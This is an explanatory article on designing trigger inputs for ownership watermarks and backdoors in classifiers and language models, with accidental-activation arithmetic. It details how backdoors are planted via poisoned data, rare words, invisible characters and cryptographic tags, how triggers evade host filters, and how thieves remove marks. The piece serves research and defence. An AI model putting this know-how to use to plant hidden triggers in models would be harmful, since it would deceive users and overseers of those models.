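# Choosing watermark and backdoor trigger inputs that legitimate users rarely send

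## How secret inputs can show who made a model

A trigger-based watermark is a mark of ownership that the owner of a machine-learning model trains into its answers. The owner picks a short list of unusual inputs, pairs each with an answer nobody would expect, and trains the model until it gives those answers reliably. The model should behave as before on all other inputs. If the owner later suspects that a competitor's product runs on a copy of the model, they send the product the listed inputs and count how many of the paired answers come back. An independently built model is unlikely to give many of them, so a high count is evidence of copying.

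Each listed input is a trigger input, and the list together with its answers is the trigger set. The host is whoever runs the suspected copy and answers the owner's queries. The method is appealing mainly because it needs only ordinary answers from the host. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual situation, in which someone obtains a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), retrains them, compresses them or merges them with another model's, and then offers the result through an interface that hides the weights. The owner might compare the weights directly if they could open the copy, but when they can only send queries, they have to find the evidence in the replies.

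In much of the literature on language models, "watermark" has a second meaning, which is a statistical signal in generated text that shows a machine wrote it. Researchers use "fingerprint" for evidence of which model they are dealing with, so they usually call a trigger-based watermark in a language model an "injected fingerprint", although the method is the same.

A 2024 dispute followed the same logic, although nobody had planted anything. Llama3-V, a model from two Stanford students and a third developer, could read characters from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts held at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist who had worked on an earlier model with the same skill. Liu said that the Tsinghua team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and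 had never published the data, yet Llama3-V could read them and made the same errors. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the students apologised and conceded that their architecture was "very similar" to that of the Chinese project's model. The shared errors were the most damaging evidence, because two good models will agree on many correct readings but are unlikely to make the same mistakes independently. An owner who plants a trigger set arranges in advance for copies to share unusual outputs like these.

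### One technique for attack and for ownership

The general technique, training a model to behave differently on trigger inputs, is called a backdoor and was first described as an attack. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and then checks only its accuracy on held-back test images. A dishonest firm can slip altered images with false labels into the training data. Gu and colleagues used this method to build a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than 1%, so the customer's check would have missed the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on such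 attacks, likewise describes backdoors that lie dormant through normal testing and activate when their trigger appears.

Owners want that dormancy from a watermark. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the mechanism as a rule in which the model gives a special response if a check finds the trigger in the input, and its ordinary response otherwise. The same rule can serve sabotage, as when a sticker triggers a false speed limit, or proof of origin, as when a secret phrase triggers a string that names the developer. In Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, Beat Buesser of IBM Research calls these uses "two sides of the same technique" and says they differ mainly in the user's goals.

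The different goals lead to different designs, though. Someone attacking the street-sign reader wants the sticker to work on any stop sign, in any light and from any angle, while the owner of a watermark wants the secret response on the listed inputs and ideally only on those.

### Keys, marking and verification

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) adapted backdoor attacks to prove who owns a model. The weakness in the title is over-parameterisation, meaning that a large network has far more capacity than its task requires, enough to also memorise arbitrary associations. *EverTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen language models, describes the trigger-and-response methods now used for language models as descending from this line of work.

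In key generation, one of the scheme's three procedures, the owner draws a set of inputs, called the trigger set, and gives each a wrong label. The owner then seals each input and label in a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can read the contents until the owner opens the commitment, and the owner cannot change them in the meantime. The trigger set and the random strings that open the commitments make up the secret marking key. The commitments make up the verification key, which the owner can publish.

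Marking a model means training it on the trigger set, either together with the ordinary data from the start or after the model is finished. For verification, the owner gives the secret key to a trusted party, such as a judge. The judge checks that the labels are wrong and that the boxes open properly, then queries the suspected model and accepts the claim if it returns the listed labels for all but a small permitted fraction of the inputs.

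The owner must publish the locked boxes before any dispute. Otherwise, a fraudster could take someone else's model, record its answers to some odd images, and present those as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues suggest using a time-stamped public record. Verification also reveals the trigger inputs, and a thief who learns them can retrain the copy to answer them differently. The basic scheme therefore works only if the verifier keeps the inputs secret. For public use, Adi and colleagues sketch a more elaborate scheme in which the owner proves the claim without revealing all the inputs.

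The experiments used 100 abstract images, each assigned a class at random. One was labeled "automobile". Classes such as automobile, cat and ship don't describe an abstract image, so the owner's label is arbitrary.

Because the images and labels are chosen at random, anyone who has to commit to a list of labels before seeing the model can only guess, and with ten classes each guess is right about one time in ten. Knowing some of the pairs also reveals nothing about the others, so the owner can disclose part of the list in one dispute and keep the rest secret. Adi and colleagues add that randomness makes it extremely hard to attack the watermark by working backwards through the network.

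The experiments used an 18-layer image network trained on three standard photograph collections: CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred) and ImageNet (about a thousand). Adding two trigger images to each batch of ordinary images gave the best results.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on trigger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
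| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

The marked models gave all 100 secret labels, while the unmarked ones matched about as many as random guessing would. Marking hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy rose slightly. Because an unmarked model matched only 7 of the labels, a copy could lose much of its mark and still be identified. If an unmarked ten-class model matched each label independently with probability one in ten, its chance of matching 50 or more of the 100 would be below one in 10²³. A longer list would widen the margin, but Adi and colleagues warn that lengthening it too far reduces the model's ordinary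 accuracy.

Later schemes also count successes on secret inputs, but the details differ. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, describe the standard way to mark a classifier, which is to train it to minimise the error on ordinary data plus λ times the error on the trigger set. The number λ sets how much weight the mark gets in training. A language model replies with text instead of a label, so Cui and colleagues count a success when the reply begins with the target text. The share of successes is the fingerprint success rate. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the owner fixes a threshold in advance and declares the suspected model a derivative only if the share of matches reaches it.

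A threshold protects makers of innocent models from false accusations, but it doesn't prevent users of the marked model from triggering the secret response by accident.

### The trigger set and the firing region

Three quantities describe the users' risk. Let P be the user distribution, which gives the probability P(x) that a legitimate query is the input x. Let T be the trigger set. Let R be the firing region, which contains every input that produces the secret response, including inputs the owner never chose. When a classifier's secret responses are ordinary labels, an input belongs to R only if the marking caused its label, so an image of a car isn't in R merely because the model labels it an automobile. The accidental activation rate is P(R), the probability that a legitimate query falls in R, which equals the sum of P(x) over all inputs x in R.

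P(T), the probability that a user sends something on the list, is a poor substitute for P(R). The owner knows T exactly, and for 100 abstract images or a few random strings P(T) is practically zero. But training adjusts weights that the model uses for all inputs, and those weights respond to features such as a shape, a word or a position in the sentence, so an unlisted input that shares enough of these features with a trigger can get the same response. If the mark works, R, the set of all inputs that get that response, contains all of T and usually a good deal more. P(R) is therefore at least as large as P(T) and may be vastly larger.

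Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured this spillover in *From Construction to Injection*. They tested language models whose triggers were natural English phrases on other text that contained those phrases. When a phrase came at the end of a sentence, the secret response appeared about 60% of the time, but only around 5% of the time if the phrase was in lower case. At the start of a sentence, the rate was under 9% for every method they tried of planting the phrases. So the secret response also appears on inputs outside the trigger set, in a pattern that an owner could hardly guess from reading the set.

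These percentages are not accidental activation rates, because each assumes that a user has already typed the phrase. To get the phrase's contribution to P(R), the owner has to multiply by how often users do that. The result can be tiny and still matter, since popular services handle so many queries. Suppose a service receives 100 million queries a day and its accidental activation rate is one in a million. The expected number of activations is

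100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100 a day,

or about 36,500 a year. Each of them is a person who asked for something ordinary and got a wrong label or an irrelevant string. Some of those people will post the odd exchange online, and the host may find it in the logs, so accidental activation threatens the secret as well as the service. At the same volume, a phrase that ends one query in ten million and fires 60% of the time adds six activations a day, even if no user ever sends the bare trigger. To get down to one activation a year, the owner would need a rate below about three in a hundred billion.

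Ordinary accuracy tests are far too coarse to detect any of this. Adi and colleagues report accuracy to a hundredth of a percentage point, or one input in ten thousand, and a rate of one in a million is a hundred times smaller. Their proof that marking preserves the model's function gives a fine bound on average error, but it puts no useful limit on P(R). They start from a model that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs outside the trigger set, and they bound the marked model's total error by ε + n/|D|, where n is the number of trigger inputs and |D| is the number of possible inputs. The added term covers only the listed trigger inputs, and it treats every possible input as equally likely. If the mark also affects unlisted inputs, the extra errors are counted in ε, which is already about 6% for a classifier with 94% accuracy. A trial of a few thousand queries in which none triggers the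 mark can't establish a rate as low as one in a million either.

### What a trigger has to achieve

A long random string may not be enough as a secret input, even though users would rarely send one, because the host may be a thief with every reason to defeat the check. In the threat model of Cui and colleagues, the host has the full weights and may know that the model carries a mark, but not what the mark looks like. Such a host can screen incoming queries and refuse suspicious ones, or alter the model to try to erase the mark.

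The owner therefore needs a trigger that legitimate users rarely set off, that the host can't easily spot, and that still produces the response after the model is changed. The mark must also leave the model's ordinary abilities intact, but that depends more on the training than on the trigger. Each of the three demands on the trigger is fairly easy to meet alone, but the first two can conflict. Users are unlikely to send random strings, but these have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability, so a host can filter them out. Fluent English passes that filter but brings back the accidental activations that Li and colleagues measured in their study of natural phrases. Whether the response survives depends on how the owner plants the mark as well as on the trigger. Adi and colleagues found that marks present from the start of training withstood later fine-tuning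 at least as well as marks added to a finished model.

Owners can look for inputs that users rarely send in three broad ways. They can use structural rules to pick inputs that the format or logic of normal data excludes, such as a combination of values that no valid record can contain. They can use general heuristics to pick inputs that tend to be uncommon anywhere, such as noise, gibberish or rare words, without studying the particular model's users. Or they can scan a record of observed queries, or the model itself, for regions that ordinary use seems to leave empty.

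## Using structural rules to find inputs that normal data excludes

A structural rule starts from a constraint that legitimate inputs obey. In a photograph, every pixel's brightness lies between black and white. In a customer database, nobody's first purchase comes before their date of birth. The owner creates a trigger that either breaks such a constraint or meets an extra condition that no user would meet by chance, such as ending a message with a secret code. The owner doesn't need a record of past queries, because the reason to expect that users won't send the trigger comes from what the data mean.

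A constraint can hold because software enforces it or because people have no reason to break it. If a web form rejects impossible dates, users can't set off a trigger that contains one, but the owner can't send the trigger through that form to test a suspected copy either. If nothing checks the dates, the owner's query gets through, but so do other people's typing mistakes. The owner therefore wants a constraint that users follow even though the host's software doesn't enforce it, which is harder to find than the basic idea suggests.

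### Numbers outside the normal range

The simplest trigger of this kind is a single number that is too large. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, studied it as an attack on models that read tables, where each row is a record and each column, or feature, holds one property. They trained three neural networks built for tables, called TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, on four datasets covering forest types, particle collisions, loans and astronomical objects. To get an out-of-bounds trigger, they took a feature's largest value and went a tenth of its range further:

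trigger value = maximum + 0.1 × (maximum − minimum).

If loans in the training data run from $1,000 to $41,000, the trigger value is $45,000. Pleiter and colleagues wrote the value into a small share (the poisoning rate) of the training rows and relabelled those rows with the class they wanted the trigger to produce.

Altering one feature was usually enough for the backdoor to work. With 0.5% of the rows poisoned, most combinations of model and dataset gave the chosen class for nearly every triggered record, and accuracy on ordinary records barely moved. The main exception was SAINT, which didn't reliably give the chosen class for more than 99% of triggered records on the forest data with one altered feature, even at 1% poisoning. Pleiter and colleagues suggest that models may learn these triggers easily because the trigger value never appears with any other label.

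The same value stands out to anyone who looks through the training data, so they also built in-bounds triggers, which contain only values from the normal range. They picked the three features that most influence the classification and tried several settings for them, including each feature's minimum and mode (its most common value).

| Trigger | Features altered | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
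| Out of bounds, 10% past the range | 1 to 3 | 0.5% | About 100% in most cases |
| In bounds, minimum values | 3 | Up to 0.4% | About 100%, except SAINT on the astronomical data |
| In bounds, most common values | 3 | Up to 3% | About 100% in most cases; 90% on average for SAINT on the astronomical data |

Pleiter and colleagues chose the most common values because these attract the least attention. They attribute the higher poisoning rate to the trigger being harder to learn, since the model must respond to the three values together but not to any one alone.

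Three values that are each common can form a rare combination. The probability that a record has values a, b and c is P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b), which can be tiny for two reasons. First, a feature with thousands of possible values may have a mode that covers only 1% of records, and three independent features like that all take their modes in only one record in a million. Second, the values may rarely occur together. Many people in a population register are 19 and many draw a retirement pension, but hardly anyone is in both groups. If neither reason applies, the method fails badly. For example, if each mode covers half the records and the features are independent, one legitimate record in eight carries the trigger. Pleiter and colleagues therefore searched the clean records for their combination and found no match. They concede that no theory guarantees its absence, so the in-bounds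 trigger is only partly a structural rule and also depends on checking the data.

In the particle-collision data, the in-bounds values led even a clean model to predict the target class in most cases. An attacker can tolerate this, but an owner can't use that prediction to prove a model was copied, because an innocent competitor's model would probably give it too. An owner who uses in-bounds values has to test them on unmarked models first and pick a label that those models don't produce.

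Out-of-bounds values avoid this search, but the system may reject or change them. If a lender's limit is $41,000, its form may reject a request for $45,000. Or the software may clip the request, replacing any number beyond a limit with the limit itself, so that the model receives an ordinary request for $41,000. If nothing rejects or clips the number, the trigger works, but real tables also contain impossible numbers. Databases often store a missing value as −999 or 9999, and people type an extra zero or enter cents where the form expects dollars.

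These errors matter because the watermark usually fires on a range of values, not just the one the owner chose. The poisoned data doesn't determine where between $41,000 and $45,000 the secret response should begin. A decision tree, for example, sorts records by comparing a feature with a threshold. If it learns the trigger from this one feature, it will put a threshold somewhere in the gap and treat everything above it alike. Pleiter and colleagues confirmed that their attacks also work on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many such trees. An applicant who types 410,000 by mistake could then set off the watermark, and so could every honest applicant for $50,000 once the lender raises its limit. The owner can narrow the range by adding other out-of-range values to the training data with their ordinary labels, but this makes the pattern harder to learn.

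An early image watermark used values much further outside the normal range. Image classifiers usually receive pixel values between 0 and 1, but Li, Willson and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Unforgeable Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, used 2000 and −2000. Their trigger was a small square, six pixels by six in the experiments, in which every pixel took one of these two values. They trained the model to give one fixed label to any image containing the square, and they derived the pattern, its position and the label from the owner's digital signature. They chose such extreme values mainly to make the model so certain of the label that later training would hardly change it.

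Li and colleagues also trained the model on the reversed pattern, with 2000 and −2000 swapped, and taught it to ignore that square and classify the image underneath as usual. They did this to stop a rival from adding a second watermark, but it also helps prevent accidental activation. A model that responded to any extremely bright or dark pixel would get these examples wrong, so the training pushes it to respond to the pattern rather than to extreme values alone. For a 28-by-28 image of a digit, with ten possible labels, their formula gives a random guess at the position, pattern and label about a 1 in 360 trillion chance of being right. The formula counts only the exact pattern, though, and a model may also respond to a square with a few wrong pixels.

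Extreme pixel values are hard to deliver in practice. Li and colleagues point out that networks accept pixels of any real value, and their verifier can feed in such values directly because it has read access to the model. An owner who can reach the model only through a website can't do this. A standard 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the host's software typically divides by 255, so no such file can produce 2000. If the host accepts raw numbers but clips them to the normal range, 2000 becomes 1 and −2000 becomes 0. The model then receives a small patch of black and white pixels, which it wasn't trained to link to the secret label.

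### Categories, where an impossible value may not fit

Many features are categories, such as job or marital status, and have no range to exceed. Software usually turns them into numbers by one-hot encoding, which creates a column for each possible value and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. No valid record can have a 1 under both "married" and "single", but the owner can't submit a row that does. The owner sends the host a word or a menu choice, and the host's software fills in the columns with a single 1 for each feature. Pleiter and colleagues also note that categorical features may not allow out-of-bounds values at all.

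If the marital status field accepts free text, the owner could enter a status that doesn't exist, such as "volcano". Some encoders respond to an unknown category with an error. Others assign it to "other" or fill the row with zeros, so the model receives the same numbers for "volcano", for the misspelling "marired" and for a new legal status that the form's designers forgot. If the owner trains the secret response on that row of zeros, every such applicant will trigger it.

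Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, found a way to include categories in a trigger without breaking the format. They replace one-hot encoding with a single number for each category, calculated from how often it occurs:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1),

where c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category in that feature. Suppose that in a housing column 601 people own, 301 rent, 49 live rent-free and 49 lodge. Owning gets 0, renting gets 300/600 = 0.5, and each of the other two gets 552/600 = 0.92. The model couldn't tell those two apart, so the method adds a small offset to one of them, which makes it 0.93. A lookup table records which number stands for which category.

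Once every feature is a number, the attacker can use standard optimisation to find one set of small changes that pushes almost any record towards the target class. The attacker adds these changes to a record, clips each feature to the range seen in the data, and uses the table to convert the numbers back to real categories. Tajalli and colleagues report that the attack had success rates of up to 100% across five datasets and four model types, and that it also worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service.

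*CatBack* alters a record so that each field still holds a permitted value. The altered record can therefore pass a form that checks the fields one by one, but no structural rule prevents a legitimate user from sending the same record. An owner could make this less likely by choosing rare categories, but finding them requires counting records in the data rather than applying a structural rule.

An owner who wants to keep a rule can look for contradictions between fields. A 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience is within the limits for both age and experience, so checking each field separately would miss the contradiction, but comparing the two would catch it. Errors in real data can produce the same kind of contradiction. For example, software that fills in missing dates of birth with 1 January 1970, a common default, records some teenagers who are still at school as middle-aged.

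### Conditions spread over several turns of a conversation

People can type almost anything into a chatbot, so ordinary text has few hard rules for a trigger to break. *CTCC* (2025), a fingerprinting method for language models, instead uses a relation between messages: the model gives its secret response when a user contradicts something they said earlier. In the paper's example, the user writes "I don't like drinking water" and later "I drank three bottles of water today". Each message is fluent English, so hosts that screen for odd inputs are less likely to flag it, and neither message should trigger the response on its own.

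The training data are meant to teach this with 2,000 short conversations:

- 500 contain a contradiction and end with the secret response.
- 500 begin the same way, but the later message is consistent with the earlier one and the model replies normally.
- 1,000 are natural conversations on general topics, with no contradiction and normal replies.

Because of the consistent conversations, someone who says they dislike water appears equally often before the secret response and before a normal one. The model therefore can't predict the correct reply from the opening alone and has to use what comes next. This is a good general technique for any trigger made of parts. The owner trains the model on each part without the others, paired with ordinary responses.

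*CTCC* applies it to only one of the two parts. None of its three sets repeats the later message after a different opening, so the model is never directly trained to treat "I drank three bottles of water today" as harmless on its own. A model could do fairly well in training by reacting to features typical of the contradicting messages, and the test conversations wouldn't expose this shortcut because they have the same structure. Adding a fourth set with the same later messages after neutral or agreeing openings would fix this.

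In the reported tests on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, the secret response appeared for every contradiction and for none of the 200 other conversations. It also never appeared for 200 natural multi-turn prompts or 5,000 samples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. However, Dolly's entries are single requests with answers, so they have no earlier message to contradict unless someone strings them together.

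About half of the contradictions in the test were new to the model. The model's success on these is the method's main attraction, because an owner whose triggers leak can write new ones under the same rule without retraining. But the model can also respond to contradictions that nobody planned as triggers, and users do contradict themselves. They change their minds, correct a mistake, or say they are vegetarian and then ask for a chicken recipe because guests are coming. Even the example about water isn't strictly a contradiction, since people drink things they don't like. Contradictions are unusual in conversation but possible, unlike a pixel value of 2000 in an image file.

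*CTCC* adds an argument from position. The owner trains the model on contradictions between particular turns, such as the first and second, so a contradiction elsewhere shouldn't count. If a conversation has i turns and a contradiction is equally likely between any two of them, it falls on the chosen pair with probability

p = 2 / (i × (i − 1)).

This gives 1/6 for four turns and 1/45 for ten. The paper calls the probability vanishingly small, which is too generous. Suppose that a service handles 100 million ten-turn conversations a day and that one in a thousand contains a contradiction. Then

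100,000,000 × 0.001 × 1/45 ≈ 2,200

of them have it in the chosen place every day. In a two-turn conversation the formula gives 1, so position offers no protection. The argument also assumes that the model has learned to care about position, and that contradictions are no more common between neighbouring messages, where people tend to correct themselves.

The host's software can unintentionally stop this rule from working. Many applications save money by sending the model only the latest messages, or a summary of the earlier ones. If this removes the first half of the contradiction, the model receives only one ordinary sentence. The owner can't run the test at all on a service that accepts only single questions.

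### Conditions that only a secret key can satisfy

Cryptography offers a condition that users can't meet by accident, however unusual their inputs are. A message authentication code computes a short string of bits, called a tag, from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can check that the tag belongs to the message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing many valid pairs of messages and tags.

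Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, use such tags as triggers. The owner writes any prompt, computes its tag and appends it. A small program next to the model takes a fixed-length piece from the end of every incoming prompt and checks whether it is a valid tag for the rest. If so, the program replaces the model's answer with a statement of ownership. Otherwise, it passes on the answer unchanged.

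Because the weights are unchanged, the watermark can't damage ordinary answers unless the check fires by mistake. Zhao and colleagues prove that this practically never happens. Any prompt that sets off the check must contain a valid tag, so an efficient procedure that found such a prompt without the key would have forged a tag. If forgery is infeasible, finding such a prompt is too, and an ordinary user who isn't trying has no better chance.

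The length of the tag sets the accident rate. A tag of 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the end of an ordinary prompt matches the correct one with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. At a billion queries a day, the expected number of accidents is

1,000,000,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a day,

or one in about 50 million years. Each bit removed doubles the rate, so the length deserves some care. With a 32-bit tag the same service would have 0.23 accidents a day, or about 85 a year.

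The other rules depend on some belief about users, for example that they don't ask for $45,000 or contradict themselves in their second message. Here the owner doesn't need to estimate the user distribution, because the bound is the same for any prompts that people write without the key. The bound doesn't cover copied prompts. If one of the owner's test prompts ends up on a public forum, its tag remains valid, and anyone who pastes the whole prompt into the service will trigger the response.

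A tag fits only one exact message, which rules out accidental triggers but also means that a trigger usually stops working if the host's software trims a space or corrects a spelling. Zhao and colleagues accept that a dishonest host could disable triggers by altering the input, but they argue that this would put the quality of its service at risk. Rewriting every prompt would carry that risk, but chatbot operators routinely improve their service by placing their own instructions before the user's text. A check that computes the tag over everything it receives would then fail on every genuine trigger, so it has to identify where the user's text begins.

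The raw tag is also conspicuous because it looks like a string of garbled characters. Zhao and colleagues hide the tag in fluent text instead. A language model continues the owner's prompt. At each step, the method splits the model's vocabulary into two halves and uses the next bit of the tag to decide which half the next token (a word or part of a word) must come from. The check recovers the bits by identifying which half each token belongs to. At one bit per token, a 64-bit tag needs 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words.

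### A check in code and a check in the weights

These guarantees all depend on a program that runs beside the model, which limits what the watermark can prove. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that buys access to the owner's model, passes its customers' questions along and presents the answers as its own system's. The owner still runs the model and the check, so sending a tagged question through the company's service exposes the copying. Someone who steals the weights gets a model without the check, and someone who also steals the program can delete it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a valid tag also keeps the mark from passing to a model that a competitor trains on the original's answers, because a competitor who can't produce a valid tag never collects a marked answer.

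Training the check into the weights instead, by showing the model thousands of tagged prompts with the secret response, would not work as intended because the tags are secure. Zhao and colleagues call their triggers "unlearnable" because even a person who has collected many valid ones can't make another. An ordinary training run that sees only examples can't learn the rule either, since the tags look like random bits. The network may memorise the examples, which leaves the owner with an ordinary trigger set, or it may learn a looser rule, such as giving the secret response whenever a prompt ends in gibberish. A customer who pastes in a serial number or an error code could then trigger the response by accident, and the figure of one accident in 50 million years would no longer apply.

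An engineer can avoid the learning problem by setting the weights directly, because the layers of a neural network can carry out any fixed logical calculation, including the check of a tag or a digital signature. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which Zhao and colleagues name as their inspiration, uses signatures to plant a backdoor in any model. It shows that someone who can only send queries to the original and altered models can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Ordinary users can only send queries too, so the method still protects against them triggering the backdoor by accident, and the check is now copied along with the weights. But a thief who has the weights can also inspect and edit them. A hand-built signature check plays no part in ordinary answers, so a thief who finds it can remove it without making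 the model any worse.

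## Using general heuristics such as noise, gibberish and rare words

General heuristics are assumptions about users' habits. People photograph objects and write in sentences, so they seldom upload pictures of static or type "tq". These inputs break no rule of format or logic, so the host's software will usually accept the owner's query. But users can send similar inputs too, and their habits differ from one service to the next. The abstract images that Adi and colleagues used depend on such an assumption, because people who want a photo classified have little reason to upload abstract art.

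### A stamp, a stray picture or noise

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) proposes three kinds of trigger image. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an IBM patent by four of the same researchers, explains how to make each kind.

The patent's preferred triggers are images with added content. The owner takes training photographs of cars, prints the word "TEST" on them and changes their label to "airplane". The model trains on these together with the unaltered photographs, so it learns to label stamped cars as airplanes and other cars correctly. The owner assumes that users' pictures don't carry the stamp. According to the patent, the response should depend on the stamp's wording, position, colour and font, but the training data do little to teach the model these distinctions.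 As Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, every stamped image has the same text in the same place. A model that labelled any car with writing on it an airplane would therefore make no mistakes in training, unless the unaltered photographs included other lettering.

For unrelated images, the owner adds pictures from a different field, such as handwritten 1s in a photo classifier, and labels them "airplane". The patent describes this as giving the model a new function, so the model should respond to 1s in anyone's handwriting. The owner therefore has to assume that users never send anything from a whole category, whereas Adi and colleagues had their model memorise 100 separate images with random labels. As the patent notes, the number of unrelated categories is unlimited, so a thief will struggle to guess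 the right one. A user who uploads a 1 by mistake could still trigger the watermark, but the harm is slight because a photo classifier has no correct label for a handwritten 1 anyway.

The last kind is Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The owner adds it to training photographs and relabels them. The patent concedes that the model may learn either of two things. If it memorises the specific noise, only that pattern works. If it generalises, any Gaussian noise can produce the secret response. The difference for users is enormous. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and two independent noise patterns of that size typically have a correlation of only about

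1 / √3,072 ≈ 0.02,

so a model that had memorised one pattern would practically never mistake another for it. A model that had learned "grainy pictures are airplanes" could respond to photographs taken in poor light.

All the triggers in a set share one target label, according to *SoK* (2021), a review of image watermarks. This weakens the evidence because an innocent competitor's model that happens to label grainy cars as airplanes may match the entire set, while with random labels it would match only about one trigger in ten. The patent assumes that unmarked models classify such queries at random and says that one query can be enough to detect a copy. As with in-bounds values in tables, an owner shouldn't rely on that without testing unmarked models first.

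Researchers now use these designs mainly for comparison. *ChainMarks* (2025) compares its own watermark with all three. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) list them among the established ways to make triggers, and warn that backdoor watermarks in general have no complete guarantee of robustness.

### Thousands of triggers from one picture

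Those methods need the training data, which the owner may not have. A company that buys a model and wants to mark it, for example, may never see the photographs behind it. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, get by with one out-of-distribution picture, meaning one that doesn't resemble the training data. Their default is a busy Japanese street scene from a free photo site. The method has five steps:

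1. The owner chooses the picture and keeps the choice secret.
2. Software cuts it into small patches and rotates, skews and recolours them, which yields as many different images as the owner wants.
3. The original model labels every patch. It might call one patch a dog and another a truck, and the method treats these guesses as correct.
4. The owner adds a small pattern to 10% of the patches and gives all of these the same secret label, such as "plane".
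5. The model trains on both groups. During part of this training, the method also makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights, so that the mark learns to withstand tampering.

Leaving out the harmful changes, training minimises

Σ ℓ(new(x), old(x)) + Σ ℓ(new(x + pattern), secret label),

where the first sum runs over the plain patches, the second over the marked ones, and ℓ measures the error. The first sum explains why the method needs no training data. It doesn't ask whether a patch really shows a dog, only whether the new model still agrees with the old one. A busy picture contains many edges, textures and colours, so agreement on thousands of its patches preserves most of the model's behaviour on real photographs. An emptier picture of a bridge worked less well: the secret label appeared on about 71% of marked patches, compared with 96% for the street scene.

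On CIFAR-10, marking the model with the best-performing pattern still lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 91.0%, while marking it using the full training data lowered accuracy only to 93.8%. An unmarked model gave the secret label to about 5% of the marked patches.

The pattern protects users from accidental triggers more than the secret picture does. When Yu and colleagues put the same pattern on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, the model gave 97.7% of them the secret label. With a different pattern, on a model that reads traffic signs, only 13.3% of ordinary images got the secret label, although 94.4% of marked patches still did. The owner therefore has to assume that users' images don't contain the pattern. Yu and colleagues chose patterns from six candidates by how well they worked on the patches and how little they reduced accuracy, criteria that don't measure how often users send something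 similar. Users who upload the street scene without the pattern should be safe, since nine in ten of its unmarked patches kept their ordinary labels.

### Rare words and unlikely combinations

For text, the simplest heuristic is to pick a rare word. In *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried this with BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. They picked "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers, inserted one trigger per 100 words of ordinary text, and gave every altered text in a task the same label, such as "positive" for reviews.

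They then changed only the trigger words' embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents each word. The released model processes any text without those words exactly as it did before, so the trigger can fire only on texts that contain one. Few other methods give such a clear boundary. To estimate how often legitimate users could set off the trigger, the owner only has to know how often they type those words.

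Trigger words such as "mb", "mn" and "cf" may not be rare in every application. The version of BERT in these experiments ignores capital letters, so it treats "mb" the same as "MB" for megabytes, "mn" the same as "MN" for Minnesota, and "cf" the same as "CF" for cystic fibrosis. Gu and colleagues plotted word frequencies from film reviews, where such abbreviations are unusual, but customers contacting a phone company's help desk may often ask about megabytes.

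Invisible characters can be risky triggers because some of them appear in ordinary text, even though users can't see them. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) used invisible characters to attack text classifiers, and its examples include the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. The joiner holds many emoji together, and ordinary Persian spelling uses the non-joiner. In the paper's experiments, the invisible character also made the model process the whole word as "unknown", like any other word outside its vocabulary. An owner who uses such a trigger may therefore train the model to respond to unknown words in general.

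Chen and colleagues also recommend that a trigger overlap as little as possible with clean data while avoiding low-frequency words, which people notice. A combination of common words can meet both requirements. Gu and colleagues use "green idea nose" as their example and "green idea nose elephant joke" in their experiments. They train the model to ignore incomplete versions, so "green idea" alone shouldn't trigger the response. The marked model's accuracy on a standard set of film reviews was 91.14%, compared with 91.29% for an unmarked model.

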